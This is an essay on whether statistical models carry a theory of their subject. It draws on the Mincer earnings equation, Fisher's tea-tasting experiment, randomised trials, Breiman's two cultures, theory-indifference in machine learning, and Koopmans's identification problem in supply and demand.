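# Is statistics itself a theory? Statistical models, qualitative evidence and AI models as sources of social knowledge

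## What a statistical model assumes, and what counts as theory

Statistics uses probability to draw general conclusions from data. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and political scientists depend on it, and their main tool is the statistical model, a set of mathematical assumptions about how the data came about. People have long disagreed about whether such a model amounts to a theory of its subject. Some hold that an analyst can work on data without any theory of the people or things behind them. Others reply that every statistical model contains one. Many of them add that researchers need qualitative work, such as interviews or the close study of single cases, to supply, check or correct that theory.

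Part of the confusion comes from the word "theory," which can mean a worked-out explanation, a field's background beliefs, or any assumption at all. People can easily switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument.

### An equation for pay

Economists have studied the link between schooling and earnings for more than sixty years, largely with one equation. Jacob Mincer, a labour economist, derived it in 1958 and again, from different premises, in 1974. Its usual form is

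$$\ln w = \alpha + \rho s + \beta_0 x + \beta_1 x^2 + \varepsilon$$

where $w$ is a person's pay, $s$ is years of schooling, $x$ is years of work experience, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term, the part of that person's pay that the rest of the equation leaves out. Because pay enters as a logarithm, $\rho$ is roughly the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more year of school. To regress pay on schooling is to find the values of $\alpha$, $\rho$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ that bring the equation closest to the data. Psacharopoulos and Patrinos (2018), in *Returns to investment in education*, reviewed 1,120 estimates of the return to schooling from 139 countries and put the average private return, meaning the gain to the person and not to society, at 9% a year.

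An analyst who fits this equation makes several assumptions. The term $\rho s$ makes the relation a straight line, so the ninth year of school adds the same percentage to pay as the twelfth, and $\rho$ is the same for everybody. The usual calculation of uncertainty treats the errors as independent, although two brothers, or two workers at the same plant, may well deviate from the line in the same direction. To read $\rho$ as the effect of schooling, the analyst must also assume that the errors are unrelated to schooling, which is false if abler people stay in school longer and would have earned more anyway. Because $s$ counts only years, a year in a village primary school is treated the same as a year at a university. An average over 139 countries depends heavily on that last assumption.

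Some of these assumptions can be tested. Heckman, Lochner and Todd (2003), in *Fifty Years of Mincer Earnings Regressions*, tested several on United States census data from 1940 to 1990. When they allowed each year of schooling its own effect, the estimates departed from a straight line at the years when students earn diplomas. For white men in 1970, finishing high school brought a return of 30%, while ten years of school instead of eight brought 3%. (The return is the interest rate at which the extra lifetime pay just makes up for the pay forgone.) The equation also implies that schooling and experience act separately, so that the pay of more and less educated workers rises along parallel curves. For white men, the tests rejected this in every census after 1950, including the 1960 data that Mincer had used. The squared term for experience, the main target of earlier criticism, was also inaccurate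 but had little effect on the estimated returns.

What the slope means is harder to settle, because more than one theory leads to it. In Mincer's 1958 theory everybody is alike, and schooling costs only the pay that a person gives up while at school. Someone who leaves after $s$ years earns a constant $w(s)$ from then on. If the interest rate is $r$ and working life is long, those earnings are worth $w(s)e^{-rs}/r$ at the outset. Identical people would crowd into whichever option was worth most, so in equilibrium all options must be worth the same. That gives $w(s) = w(0)e^{rs}$, or

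$$\ln w(s) = \ln w(0) + rs$$

and the slope is simply the interest rate. The 1974 theory has no such equilibrium, and people in it may differ. A person at school puts their whole earning power into training, and each year multiplies that power by $1+\rho$. In logarithms each year therefore adds about $\rho$, as long as $\rho$ is small. Training on the job, which tapers off over a career, produces the two terms for experience. Now the slope is an average return on an investment, and it can vary from person to person. Heckman (2023), in *The Rate of Return to Schooling*, calls the two frameworks "algebraically similar" but different in economic content.

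There are other possible explanations. Schooling may raise pay by giving people skills (the human capital explanation), or a diploma may only show employers the skills a person already had (signalling). Both predict a positive slope, and so does the fact that able people stay at school longer. Kejriwal, Li and Totty (2025), in *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?*, tried to separate the three by following the same Americans over many years and inferring their unobserved abilities from their pay histories. They attributed 47% of the apparent return to ability, 39% to diploma signalling and 14% to human capital. The split depends on its own assumptions, mainly that any extra pay attached to the degree itself is signalling. Critics of that reading have long pointed out that people who finish a degree may also learn more from each year of it.

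### Describing, predicting and explaining

A wrong assumption matters more for some uses of an equation than for others. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes three uses of statistical modelling. A descriptive model summarises the structure of the data compactly, for example by showing that people in a sample with more schooling earn more, and by about how much. A predictive model predicts new observations, such as the pay of someone outside the sample. An explanatory model tests a causal hypothesis about constructs. These are abstractions, such as skill or ability, and measured variables like years of schooling only stand in for them.

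The same regression can serve all three uses, which is one reason people confuse them. Shmueli observes that social scientists mostly test causal hypotheses by fitting models of association to observational data, and that they justify this by saying "the theory itself provides the causality." The arithmetic of the pay equation does not make $\rho$ a causal effect. IZA World of Labor's *Estimating the return to schooling using the Mincer equation* lists as one of the method's drawbacks that the relationship need not be causal.

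The best model for one purpose may also be the wrong one for another. Shmueli takes the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(x)$ for a new case and splits it into three parts:

$$E\{Y-\hat f(x)\}^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

Prediction error comes from random variation that no model can remove, bias from giving the model the wrong form, and the imprecision of estimating the model from only a sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries above all to keep the bias small, because the aim is to represent the underlying relation correctly. For prediction, only the total error matters, so a researcher may accept a false but simple model whose estimates vary less from sample to sample. Shmueli shows that a wrong model can predict better than the true one.

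A researcher who has chosen explanation must still say what is to be explained. The estimand is the exact quantity the researcher wants to learn, stated separately from the method of estimating it. For schooling, it might be the gap in pay between today's workers with eleven and twelve years of school, the change in one person's lifetime earnings if that person stayed another year, or the change in everybody's earnings if a government raised the leaving age. These are different quantities, but a researcher could offer the same $\rho$ as an estimate of any of them. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that researchers should define the estimand precisely and without reference to any statistical model. Identification is the separate question of whether the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for the estimand.

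### What "theory" can mean

The philosophers of science Douglas and Magnus (2013) sort scientific claims into four levels in *State of the field*. Data are the raw, noisy observations. Phenomena are the stable patterns in the world that the data indicate. Woodward (1989), who helped introduce the distinction between data and phenomena, gives the example of the higher rate of innovation among middle-sized firms in moderately concentrated industries. Theory, in Douglas and Magnus's narrow sense, explains and predicts phenomena. Framework is the partly unspoken background that researchers need before a theory predicts anything definite, including beliefs about what their instruments do.

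Their example is people who grow up small in harsh conditions. One framework treats smallness as an adaptation and another as damage. A researcher using the adaptationist framework might form the theory that small people do better when food is scarce because they need less of it. The measured weights and meals are data, and the general relation between body mass, food and physical performance is the phenomenon. In the schooling case, the census returns are data, the true relation between schooling and pay in the population is a phenomenon, human capital is a theory, and the belief that wages track productivity is part of the framework.

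Douglas and Magnus add that the levels may merge, and that for some statistical hypotheses there may be no difference between phenomenon and theory. This matters to anyone who calls statistics a theory, since a fitted line can look like either a phenomenon or a theory. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini combine the two upper levels as "domain-theory", meaning a field's explanations, concepts and background assumptions about its subject. They distinguish this from the mathematics of learning from data, which is also a theory but isn't about any particular subject.

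The sociologist Kenneth Bollen described a statistical model as "a formal representation of a theory". If "theory" means only "assumptions", the definition is true but uninformative. If it means domain theory, the definition is hard to apply to the pay equation, because the equation represents at least two theories equally well and an analyst can fit it without holding either.

An older, related idea is that observation is theory-laden, meaning that it depends on a prior theory for its content or its justification. Pierre Duhem argued this early in the twentieth century, as did Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn around 1960. A doctor can learn nothing from a thermometer reading of 38 degrees without already accepting something about how thermometers work. This dependence does little harm while the background beliefs are sound, but it becomes serious when the observation presupposes the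 theory it is supposed to test.

*Models of Data*, by the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1962), helps answer whether statistical evidence has that defect. It analyzes a learning experiment in which a subject presses one of two keys on each of 600 trials. After each press, a light comes on above one of the keys, with probabilities that the experimenter has fixed. According to the theory under test, when a light comes on above a key, the probability $p$ of pressing that key on the next trial rises to $(1-\theta)p + \theta$, where $\theta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The theory can't be compared directly with the data, because nobody can observe $\theta$ and the theory describes infinite sequences of trials, while the experiment stops at 600. Suppes placed a hierarchy between the theory and the data: a model of the experiment, then a model of the data, then the experimental design, and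 at the bottom the unstated conditions about noise, lighting and smells. At each level, he wrote, "there is a theory in its own right."

This only partly supports the view that theory is everywhere. To decide whether the record qualifies as a model of the data, the experimenter checks that the lights followed the intended probabilities for every subject, that these probabilities held steady over the trials, and that they did not depend on what had happened before. These checks show whether the experiment was run well, and none of them involves the learning theory. Theory in the sense of statistical assumptions is present at every level, but the test does not presuppose the domain theory being tested.

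This separation isn't possible with the schooling data. No experimenter assigned people to eleven or twelve years of school, so there is no assignment schedule to check the record against, and an assumption about the errors is also an assumption about why some people left school and others stayed.

### Three claims

"Statistics is itself a theory" can therefore mean at least three things: that every statistical procedure needs assumptions, that those assumptions are claims about the subject matter, or that statistical ideas themselves provide a picture of people and society. Few people dispute the first, so the disagreement is over the other two.

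Every statistical procedure needs assumptions because its conclusions go beyond the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) gives the usual view that something other than the data has to support that step. Its opening example is a student who claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and who is right about five cups out of five. The probability of this by guessing is $1/2^5$, about 3%, which seems low enough to reject guessing. But every sequence of five answers would have that same probability if she were guessing. Five correct answers stand out only because the analyst has chosen to group the sequences by the number correct, which is a sensible choice but does not come from the data.

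The claim that a model's assumptions are claims about the subject matter is more contentious. The pay equation seems to support it, because a straight line in schooling implies that diplomas carry no special premium. That is a statement about labour markets, and the census data contradict it. The statistician Hennig (2020), in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, holds instead that models are tools for thinking about reality, and that asking whether one is true is a category error. On that view, an analyst who uses a straight line does not claim that labour markets behave that way, but treats them as if they did for a particular purpose. This is a good answer to people who dismiss a model simply because it is false. It does less to show that the analyst can do without domain theory, because judging that a straight line will do for a given purpose takes some knowledge of labour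 markets, and Hennig himself gives subject-matter knowledge a special role. Termine and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that people can build machine-learning models, which extract predictive patterns from data, without any domain theory, but need one to put the models to scientific use.

The most ambitious claim is that statistical ideas imply a picture of people and society, whatever the analyst believes about schools or wages. Mincer's more general version of the equation lets every person have their own $\alpha$, $\rho$ and $\beta$. The regression is then meant to estimate the averages, and each person's departure from them goes into the error term. A statistician can regard this as a way of organizing the calculation, while a critic can see in it a view of individuals as typical values plus deviations. Tests like those on the census data do not settle this disagreement,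 because they also use populations, averages and deviations.

Qualitative evidence comes from interviews, observation, documents or the close study of cases, and researchers use it for its content rather than its frequency. In the schooling example, the slope is consistent with both the skills and the signalling explanations, and a hiring manager's account of why applications without a diploma go unread is evidence on which is right. Notes from a few weeks in two schools may show whether a year in one is equivalent to a year in the other.

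## The view that data can be analysed without a theory of the subject

Defenders of theory-free analysis have stronger cases than the schooling data, where nobody assigned people to their years of school. Some rely on experiments, in which the researcher assigns treatments at random. Others aim only to predict new data well, without explaining them. The most recent arguments concern machine learning, where engineers use much the same software for brain scans and energy prices. All three approaches leave out theory of the subject but keep mathematical assumptions.

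### Eight cups of tea

The milk-or-tea tasting test comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who described it in 1935 with a woman as the taster. By one account she was Muriel Bristol, who studied algae at the research station where Fisher worked, and she identified every cup correctly. In Fisher (1956), *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint of that description, the experimenter prepares eight cups, four with the milk first and four with the tea first, and serves them in an order drawn from dice, cards or a table of random numbers. The woman knows that there are four of each kind, and she has to pick out the four milk-first cups. The number of sets of four she could pick is

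$$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8\times 7\times 6\times 5}{4\times 3\times 2\times 1} = \frac{1680}{24} = 70$$

Only one of the 70 possible answers is right, so a person who can't taste the difference has a 1/70 (1.4%) chance of a perfect score. Researchers usually set the threshold for statistical significance at 5%, so a perfect score is statistically significant.

Three right and one wrong does not pass. There are four ways to choose the three correct cups and four ways to choose the mistaken one, so 16 of the 70 possible sets give this score. Fisher adds the perfect set and gets 17/70, or 24%. He includes it because a score is not evidence of skill merely because it is rare. If three right were rare and four right common, getting three right would hardly show that she could taste the difference. With twelve cups there are 924 possible sets, of which 37, or 4%, contain at most one mistaken cup,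 so in the larger experiment she could make one mistake and still pass.

The important part of the argument is where the figure of 1/70 comes from. The cups differ in many ways besides the order of pouring. Some are thicker, some hold stronger tea, and the last ones are cooler than the first. Fisher says that no experimenter could list all such differences, let alone remove them. Suppose, then, that they incline the woman towards some sets and away from others, so that she picks the first possible set with probability $p_1$, the second with probability $p_2$, and so on up to $p_{70}$. Nobody knows these numbers. But the shuffle makes each set the true milk-first set with probability 1/70, whatever her inclinations are. If the order of pouring has no influence on her, the probability that her choice matches the truth is

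$$\sum_{k=1}^{70} p_k \times \frac{1}{70} = \frac{1}{70}$$

because the $p_k$ add up to 1. This holds even if the warmth of the cups makes her certain to choose one particular set. The experimenter needs no theory of taste, since the only probabilities in the calculation come from the experimenter's own dice.

Zhao (2022), in *Fisher, Statistics, and Randomization*, traces random ordering to an 1884 study in which Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested whether people could feel small differences in weight. Fisher made it a substitute for theory by basing the test on it. Researchers more often justify their tests by treating their data as a random sample from some population. Vanhove (2025), in *The population model and the randomisation model of statistical inference*, calls this a useful fiction that is demonstrably false in much of statistical practice, and points out that researchers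 can do statistics without it.

Fisher's experiment does require some knowledge of the subject, as his own example of sugar shows. If the experimenter sweetened all the milk-first cups and none of the others, the woman would sort them by sweetness and have an even chance of a perfect score, even if she could not taste the order of pouring. The shuffle protects the test against differences that the cups already had, but not against anything the experimenter adds along with the milk, and only someone who knows that sugar affects flavour would think to avoid it. Fisher also considers tossing a coin for each cup, which lowers the probability of a perfect score by luck to 1/256. He prefers four of each for a tasting test, because the coin might make all eight cups alike, which would bewilder the woman and leave her nothing to compare. This judgement about how people taste helps the experiment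 detect a real ability, but the 1/70 does not depend on it.

The conclusion is also narrow. The hypothesis being tested is that pouring order makes no difference to her judgement of any cup. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, a critique of Fisher's argument, describes this hypothesis as "very tight". A perfect score is evidence against it but does not show what she is tasting. Fisher adds that no single result is enough, because unlikely things do happen, and that a researcher has to know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result.

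### From one tea-drinker to a public policy

Researchers in medicine, education and development economics use the same device in randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives a drug or a cash grant. They usually want to know the average size of an effect. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome for person $i$, $T_i$ be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for the rest, $\beta_i$ be the effect of the treatment on that person, and $S_i$ be the combined influence of everything else:

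$$Y_i = \beta_i T_i + S_i$$

Subtracting the average outcome of the untreated group from that of the treated group gives

$$\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0 = \bar\beta_1 + (\bar S_1 - \bar S_0)$$

The first term on the right is the average effect on the people treated. The bracket is the imbalance between the groups in all other causes. If chance alone decides who is in which group, the bracket averages zero over many imagined repetitions of the trial. The effect may differ from person to person, and the researcher doesn't need to know or model the other causes. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, call this result remarkable for needing so few assumptions. Their praise carries weight because Angus Deaton, an economist, and Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher, are prominent critics of how people use trials.

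They first complain that people confuse the average over many trials with a single trial. In any one trial the bracket is almost never zero, and it may be large by bad luck. The statistician Stephen Senn likewise denies, in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness* (2020), that randomising guarantees that a difference between the groups comes from the treatment. Randomising does provide a sound way to calculate how large the chance error is likely to be.

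Ignoring what people already know also does harm. Deaton and Cartwright cite ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood of newborn babies with a severe lung condition. Its inventors based it on a well-understood theory of the disease, and when they began using it, deaths fell from 80% to 20%. A first randomised trial assigned more babies to whichever treatment was succeeding. The one baby given the usual care died, and all eleven on the machine lived. Doctors then ran a second trial, in which four of the ten babies under usual care died and none of the nine on the machine did. For a doctor who doubted the inventors, though, the first trial was weak evidence because only one baby had received the usual care. Deaton and Cartwright grant that trials are most useful for persuading people who do not share the researcher's beliefs.

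Deaton and Cartwright's main objection is that a trial does not show where else its result holds, so "credibility in estimation can lead to incredibility in use". The effect $\beta_i$ depends on what they call support factors, the conditions a cause needs in order to work. A cash grant paid to parents who send their children to school cannot raise attendance where there is no school. Estimates of the effect of such grants on attendance in a range of countries ran from −8 to +38 percentage points, and 25 of the 29 were positive. Deaton and Cartwright borrow the philosopher Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects the farmer to feed her every morning, because he always has, until he wrings her neck on Christmas morning. A randomised trial would have given her the same wrong answer, because avoiding it required understanding why the farmer fed her.

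In a US trial, Tennessee randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers in 79 schools to small or large classes, and the pupils in small classes learned more reading and mathematics. Partly because of this result, California set aside about a billion dollars to shrink its own classes, but the effort came to be regarded as a failure. Random assignment had made the teachers of small and large classes in Tennessee equally skilled on average. California had to find thousands of extra teachers at once, many of them apparently unskilled, and richer districts seem to have lured good teachers away from poorer ones. The trial was not misleading about Tennessee, but it contained no information about the supply of teachers in California.

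Raudenbush (2018), who defends randomised trials in *On randomized experimentation in education*, agrees that applying a result elsewhere takes theory. But he argues that when researchers introduce a new programme, they can hardly ever defend a comparison in which staff or participants chose who took part. In *Comments On*, his response to Deaton and Cartwright, Imbens (2018) credits attention to identification, including the use of trials, with making empirical economics far more credible than it was before the mid-1980s.

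Other defenders answer the objection about transfer. Bates and Glennerster (2017), in *The Generalizability Puzzle*, argue that human behaviour carries over from place to place better than particular programmes do. In one trial in rural India, parents received a kilogram of lentils at each of a child's vaccination visits and a set of metal plates at the end, and 39% of children in the surrounding communities completed their vaccinations, against 6% in the comparison group. Even if lentils would not work elsewhere, the tendency of small, immediate rewards to get people to do something they keep putting off might carry over. Innovations for Poverty Action, a development research group, recommends a similar four-step procedure that begins with spelling out the theory behind the programme (IPA, 2024). This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on a domain theory, here one about why parents delay.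 Randomising replaces domain theory only for the question of whether the treatment made a difference to the people in the trial.

### Breiman's two cultures

Most data on people come from records and surveys, which do not assign people to treatments at random. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman proposed a different way to analyse data without a theory of the subject. He described a "data modelling culture" that, by his estimate, included 98% of statisticians. In this culture, the analyst assumes an equation for how nature turns inputs into outcomes, estimates it, checks the fit and then reads the coefficients as facts about the world. Economists treat the pay equation this way. Breiman objected that such conclusions describe the model's mechanism, not nature's, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly.

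In the algorithmic culture, which Breiman favoured, the analyst treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for any function that predicts the outcome from the inputs. The function need not resemble the mechanism. It is judged by its error on data that were not used to fit it, so a model that has only memorised its data fails. An analyst might fit the function to nine-tenths of the cases, predict the remaining tenth, and repeat this until every case has been predicted. One of Breiman's examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each. Logistic regression, a standard equation for yes-or-no outcomes, mispredicted survival 17.4% of the time. His own method, the random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. It was wrong 12.3% of the time, a difference of about eight patients.

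Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where quite different models predict the same data about equally well, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Suppose a researcher has 30 possible predictors and wants the best equation that uses only five. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the smallest. One of them might make age and blood pressure important and another income and diet, and the data would give almost no reason to prefer either. Breiman found the same with decision trees, where removing two or three per cent of the cases could produce a quite different tree that predicted about as well.

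Breiman took this as a reason to distrust anybody who infers a theory from the best-fitting equation, and to average over many models. It also creates a problem for his own side, because if dozens of models predict equally well, predictive error cannot show which variables matter. A doctor who wants to know what to treat then needs other evidence. The pay equation raised the opposite problem, since two theories lead to the same equation. An analyst who wants an explanation can face both problems in the same study.

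*Statistical Science* printed Breiman's article with replies from several leading statisticians, including David Cox, who wrote that he would rather begin with a question or a scientific hypothesis than with data. He accepted that a directly empirical approach may be best for some tasks, such as forecasting floods in real time. But people often want predictions for conditions that the data cover only indirectly, such as how many cancers a country would avoid if it cut the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. For such questions, he thought, prediction becomes increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. This objection resembles the one Deaton and Cartwright later made about trials. It is a strong objection because held-out data come from the same source as the data used for fitting, so accuracy on them doesn't show that a model will predict well under different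 conditions.

Bradley Efron questioned Breiman's account of what statisticians should do, writing that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes and that prediction is only part of the job. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because the people who compare them know the new method best. Breiman answered that he too wanted to know how inputs relate to outcomes, and that an accurate model nobody can interpret may provide more reliable information than an interpretable one that predicts badly. For instance, analysts can scramble one variable's values and measure how much less accurate the predictions become. This is a fair reply to Efron, but it does not answer Cox's objection, because a variable may help to predict survival in one hospital's records for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.

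### Machine learning and the "end of theory"

The most famous version of this view, and also the weakest, is Chris Anderson's 2008 article "The End of Theory". Anderson, then the editor of the magazine *Wired*, wrote that with enough data "correlation is enough" and that scientists could stop proposing hypotheses and models. Burns and Mitchell had a similar ambition in their statistical studies of business cycles in the 1940s. According to *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019), the geographer Rob Kitchin replied that Anderson's argument rests on fallacies, though he allowed that businesses can find profitable patterns without explaining them.

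They also describe a result by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that is more damaging to Anderson's view. The gap between the average in a data set and the average in the whole population is the product of three terms, which measure the quality of the data, their quantity and the difficulty of the problem. If the people in the data differ systematically from the people outside it, a bigger data set mostly makes the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. To judge whether they differ, the analyst needs to know something about who ended up in the data and why.

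Philosophers have defended more careful versions of this view. According to an earlier draft by Termine and colleagues, Wolfgang Pietsch (2015) holds that machine-learning methods are theory-laden externally but not internally. Somebody must frame the problem and decide which variables could be relevant, but the method then assumes nothing about which variables cause which or what shape their relations take. On this account, an economist predicting pay would use theory in deciding to record schooling, age and region. The algorithm could then find that the twelfth year of school matters more than the eleventh, which the straight line in the pay equation rules out. Napoletani, Panza and Struppa go further and hold that prior understanding of the phenomenon plays no role in how the methods build a model, because the processing follows the form of the data and not the structure of what the data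 describe.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini take a position between these claims and the common view among philosophers that theory is present everywhere. They start by comparing machine-learning models with what physicists call phenomenological models, which are formulas that summarise measurements in a convenient mathematical form without proposing any structure behind them. For example, a physicist might fit a general-purpose curve to data on cosmic-ray showers. Like a curve that a machine-learning system fits to its training data, this model starts from measurements, has a form chosen for convenience, and is used for prediction.

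They claim that building a model is "theory-indifferent", although using it in science is not. An activity is theory-indifferent when nobody needs to refer to domain theory to carry it out, though people may still do so. Building the standard model of an epidemic, by contrast, does require domain theory. That model divides a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it, and people who have recovered or died, and its equations describe how people move between the groups. Nobody could write those equations without ideas about infection and immunity.

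The rest of the argument goes through the steps of building a machine-learning model and asks of each whether it needs theory in that way:

- **Fitting the weights.** The system has many adjustable numbers, its weights, and a formula that measures its prediction error. An automatic procedure changes the weights little by little in whatever direction reduces the error. The same procedure works for cancer risk and for income.
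- **Choosing the design.** Engineers pick the general form of the network by the format of the data. A network for sequences serves for brain signals and for energy prices, and a network for images serves for cats and for moles on the skin.
- **Choosing the variables.** Researchers who predicted psychiatric disorders from brain scans used to select measures such as the thickness of the cortex, because neuroscience suggested that they mattered. Newer networks work out their own variables from the pixels.

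The obvious objection is that a model inherits theory from its data, since biologists fill their databases with categories from biology. Termine and colleagues accept this and call it "theory-infection". They deny that it makes building the model theory-laden, because different people usually prepare the data and the engineers don't use that theory when they set the weights. They conclude that engineers can transfer such a model to a new subject without a theory of that subject. In their example, an engineer who knows nothing about joints could take Netty, an imagined network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and retrain it on images of knees to look for arthritis. An economist who wants to apply the epidemic model to financial panics, by contrast, must first argue that panics spread as diseases do.

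Machine learning differs from older statistics in how much the analyst fixes before the fitting starts, which is a difference of degree. Termine and colleagues say that in a traditional regression an expert fits the parameters with the help of domain theory, while in machine learning an algorithm does so. But an algorithm also finds the coefficients of the pay equation. Mincer's theory supplied the choice of variables and the shape of the curve. Even a flexible network needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one generalisation to another that fits the same data equally well. Termine and colleagues reply in effect that this bias comes from engineering and suits a format of data, whatever the subject.

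Examples of engineers who used theory do not refute Termine and colleagues, who claim only that the engineers need not have used it. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which they cite themselves, was designed using a great deal of biological knowledge. It would count against them only if no network without that knowledge could predict as well from the same data. Netty is a thought experiment, so a real attempt would be a better test of the claim about transfer. That claim would be false if engineers retrained such networks on many new subjects and repeatedly failed until a specialist stepped in.

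A critic could also object that labelling the data is part of building the model. Somebody has to decide which of the training scans show Alzheimer's disease, and the network learns to reproduce those decisions. If labelling counts as building, then domain theory is necessary, and the fact that someone else did the labelling is a weak reason for leaving it out. Without labelling, the thesis looks sound for many models but is weaker than its name suggests. It is then close to Pietsch's view that theory is used to frame the problem but not in the calculation.

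The standard of success also matters. Termine and colleagues count a model as accurate if it predicts well on data from the same distribution as its training data. They note that some researchers want to build domain knowledge into models so that the models keep working when conditions change, but they leave open whether engineers should do so. A network that performs well on one hospital's scans may do badly on scans from another with different machines and patients. Cox had this kind of situation in mind when he answered Breiman.

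## The view that statistical results depend on theory

Cox objected to Breiman that a method which predicts well may fail once conditions change. Tjalling Koopmans, an economist who had trained as a physicist, had raised a similar objection in *Measurement Without Theory* (1947), his review of a large statistical study of booms and slumps that kept economic theory out of its measurements. He respected the researchers' patience but argued that nobody could use their results to guide policy. The dispute that followed was partly about whether statistics needs a theory of its subject and partly about which theory it needs.

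### Measuring booms and slumps

In *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946), Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research set out to observe business cycles before explaining them. They defined a cycle as an expansion in many economic activities at about the same time, followed by an equally general recession and then a revival, the whole lasting from just over a year to ten or twelve years. They marked the peaks and troughs in long records, such as pig iron output and railroad share prices. They divided each cycle into nine stages and expressed the average at each stage as a percentage of the average for the whole cycle, so that they could compare iron with shares. From these figures they calculated how far and how quickly each series rose and fell, and whether it turned before or after business in general.

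Koopmans compared this with the work of Johannes Kepler, who found regularities in the orbits of the planets decades before Isaac Newton explained them. He thought the precedent promising but saw two differences. Newton could also draw on Galileo's experiments, while economists cannot experiment on a whole economy. However, economists know what consumers and firms want, from introspection, interviews and watching what people do, and Kepler had no comparable knowledge of planets.

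Koopmans counted qualitative evidence among the foundations of economic theory. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), he defined "theory" as the combination of knowledge of motives, laws and institutional rules, and technology with careful definitions of the variables. This is domain theory, but much of it is ordinary knowledge of how a market works.

Koopmans first criticised Burns and Mitchell's choice of what to observe. To find out whether cycles had changed over the decades, they followed seven American series, including pig iron, orders for freight cars and call money rates (the interest on loans that the lender can recall at any time). They justified the choice in a few lines, saying that theoretical studies stressed these activities and that the records were long. Koopmans replied that nobody can tell which series are relevant without some idea of how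 fluctuations arise and whom they hurt. Wild swings in call money rates may hardly matter if total employment is steady. He also noticed that manufacturers' stocks of raw materials tended to rise and fall with business, while their stocks of finished goods moved the opposite way. Burns and Mitchell dealt with this difference through formal rules for classifying such series, and at that stage did not ask why manufacturers behaved like this.

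This is a good argument about where researchers should look, but a weaker one about results, since a series has the same peaks and troughs whether or not it was well chosen.

### One market and two curves

Koopmans had a stronger argument about policy. A regularity between two economic variables usually results from several groups of people acting at once, and it lasts only as long as all of them keep acting as before. An analyst who has not traced the regularity to their behaviour cannot predict what will happen when a government changes the rules for one group.

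His 1949 article explains the difficulty with the market for a single good. Let $p$ be the price and $q$ the quantity sold, and suppose that the truth is

$$q = 100 - 2p + u \quad \text{(demand)}$$
$$q = 10 + p + v \quad \text{(supply)}$$

Buyers take two units fewer for each rise of 1 in the price, and sellers offer one unit more. The shocks $u$ and $v$ average zero and stand for everything else that affects buyers and sellers. The market settles where the two quantities are equal, so

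$$p = 30 + \frac{u-v}{3}, \qquad q = 40 + \frac{u+2v}{3}$$

An analyst sees only the prices and quantities. Suppose that the shocks are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, although the analyst does not know this. The slope from regressing $q$ on $p$ is their covariance divided by the variance of $p$:

$$\frac{(\sigma^2 - 2\sigma^2)/9}{2\sigma^2/9} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

The figure is an average of the demand slope, −2, and the supply slope, +1, with weights that depend on how much each curve moves, so it doesn't describe how either buyers or sellers behave. The regression would have given −2 if only supply had moved and +1 if only demand had moved.

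Collecting more data does not help. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. With two-thirds of the demand equation and one-third of the supply equation, the prankster gets

$$q = 70 - p + \frac{2u+v}{3}$$

and presents it as the demand curve. It slopes downwards, as a demand curve should, and every observation that satisfies the true equations satisfies this one too. One-sixth of demand and five-sixths of supply give $q = 25 + \tfrac{1}{2}p + (u+5v)/6$, which will pass for a supply curve. An infinitely long record would fit the false pair as well as the true one, so the demand slope is not identified.

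The analyst could reject this particular pair after learning that the true shocks are independent, because both false shocks contain $u$ and $v$ and so tend to rise and fall together. But independence is a claim about the market. It means that whatever makes buyers keener is unrelated to whatever makes sellers more willing.

Koopmans's own remedy uses rainfall. Suppose that a wet season adds 9 units to what sellers offer at every price and has no effect on buyers. The price then falls by 3 and the quantity rises by 6. The ratio of the two changes is $6/(-3) = -2$, which is the true slope of demand. The method works because rain shifts the supply curve along a fixed demand curve. It also exposes the prankster's false demand curve, which shifts up by 3 units in wet seasons even though the analyst has assumed that rain does not affect demand. The supply curve remains unidentified, because recovering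 it requires something that affects only buyers. Koopmans used buyers' income for this, but admitted that income is not really independent of what happens in markets.

The regression cannot show whether rain affects demand. If wet weather also kept some buyers at home and cut demand by 3 units, the price would fall by 4 and the quantity would rise by 5. The analyst would then report a slope of −1.25 and could not detect the mistake from the data on price, quantity and rain. Only someone who knows how people buy the good can judge whether it is reasonable to assume that rain has no effect on demand. Koopmans used similar knowledge when he noted that his equations fit wild fruit better than most crops. People can pick more wild fruit as soon as its price rises, while the supply of most crops responds only after a delay.

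The difference matters as soon as a government acts. If sellers have to pay a tax of 9 on each unit, the price rises to 33 and the quantity falls from 40 to 34. An analyst who knows that the price will be 33 and relies on the regression slope will forecast 38.5. That slope is perfectly good for predicting quantity from price while the market carries on as before, and it fails when the tax changes the pattern. (In the 1970s Robert Lucas turned a similar argument against the large statistical models that had grown out of Koopmans's approach.)

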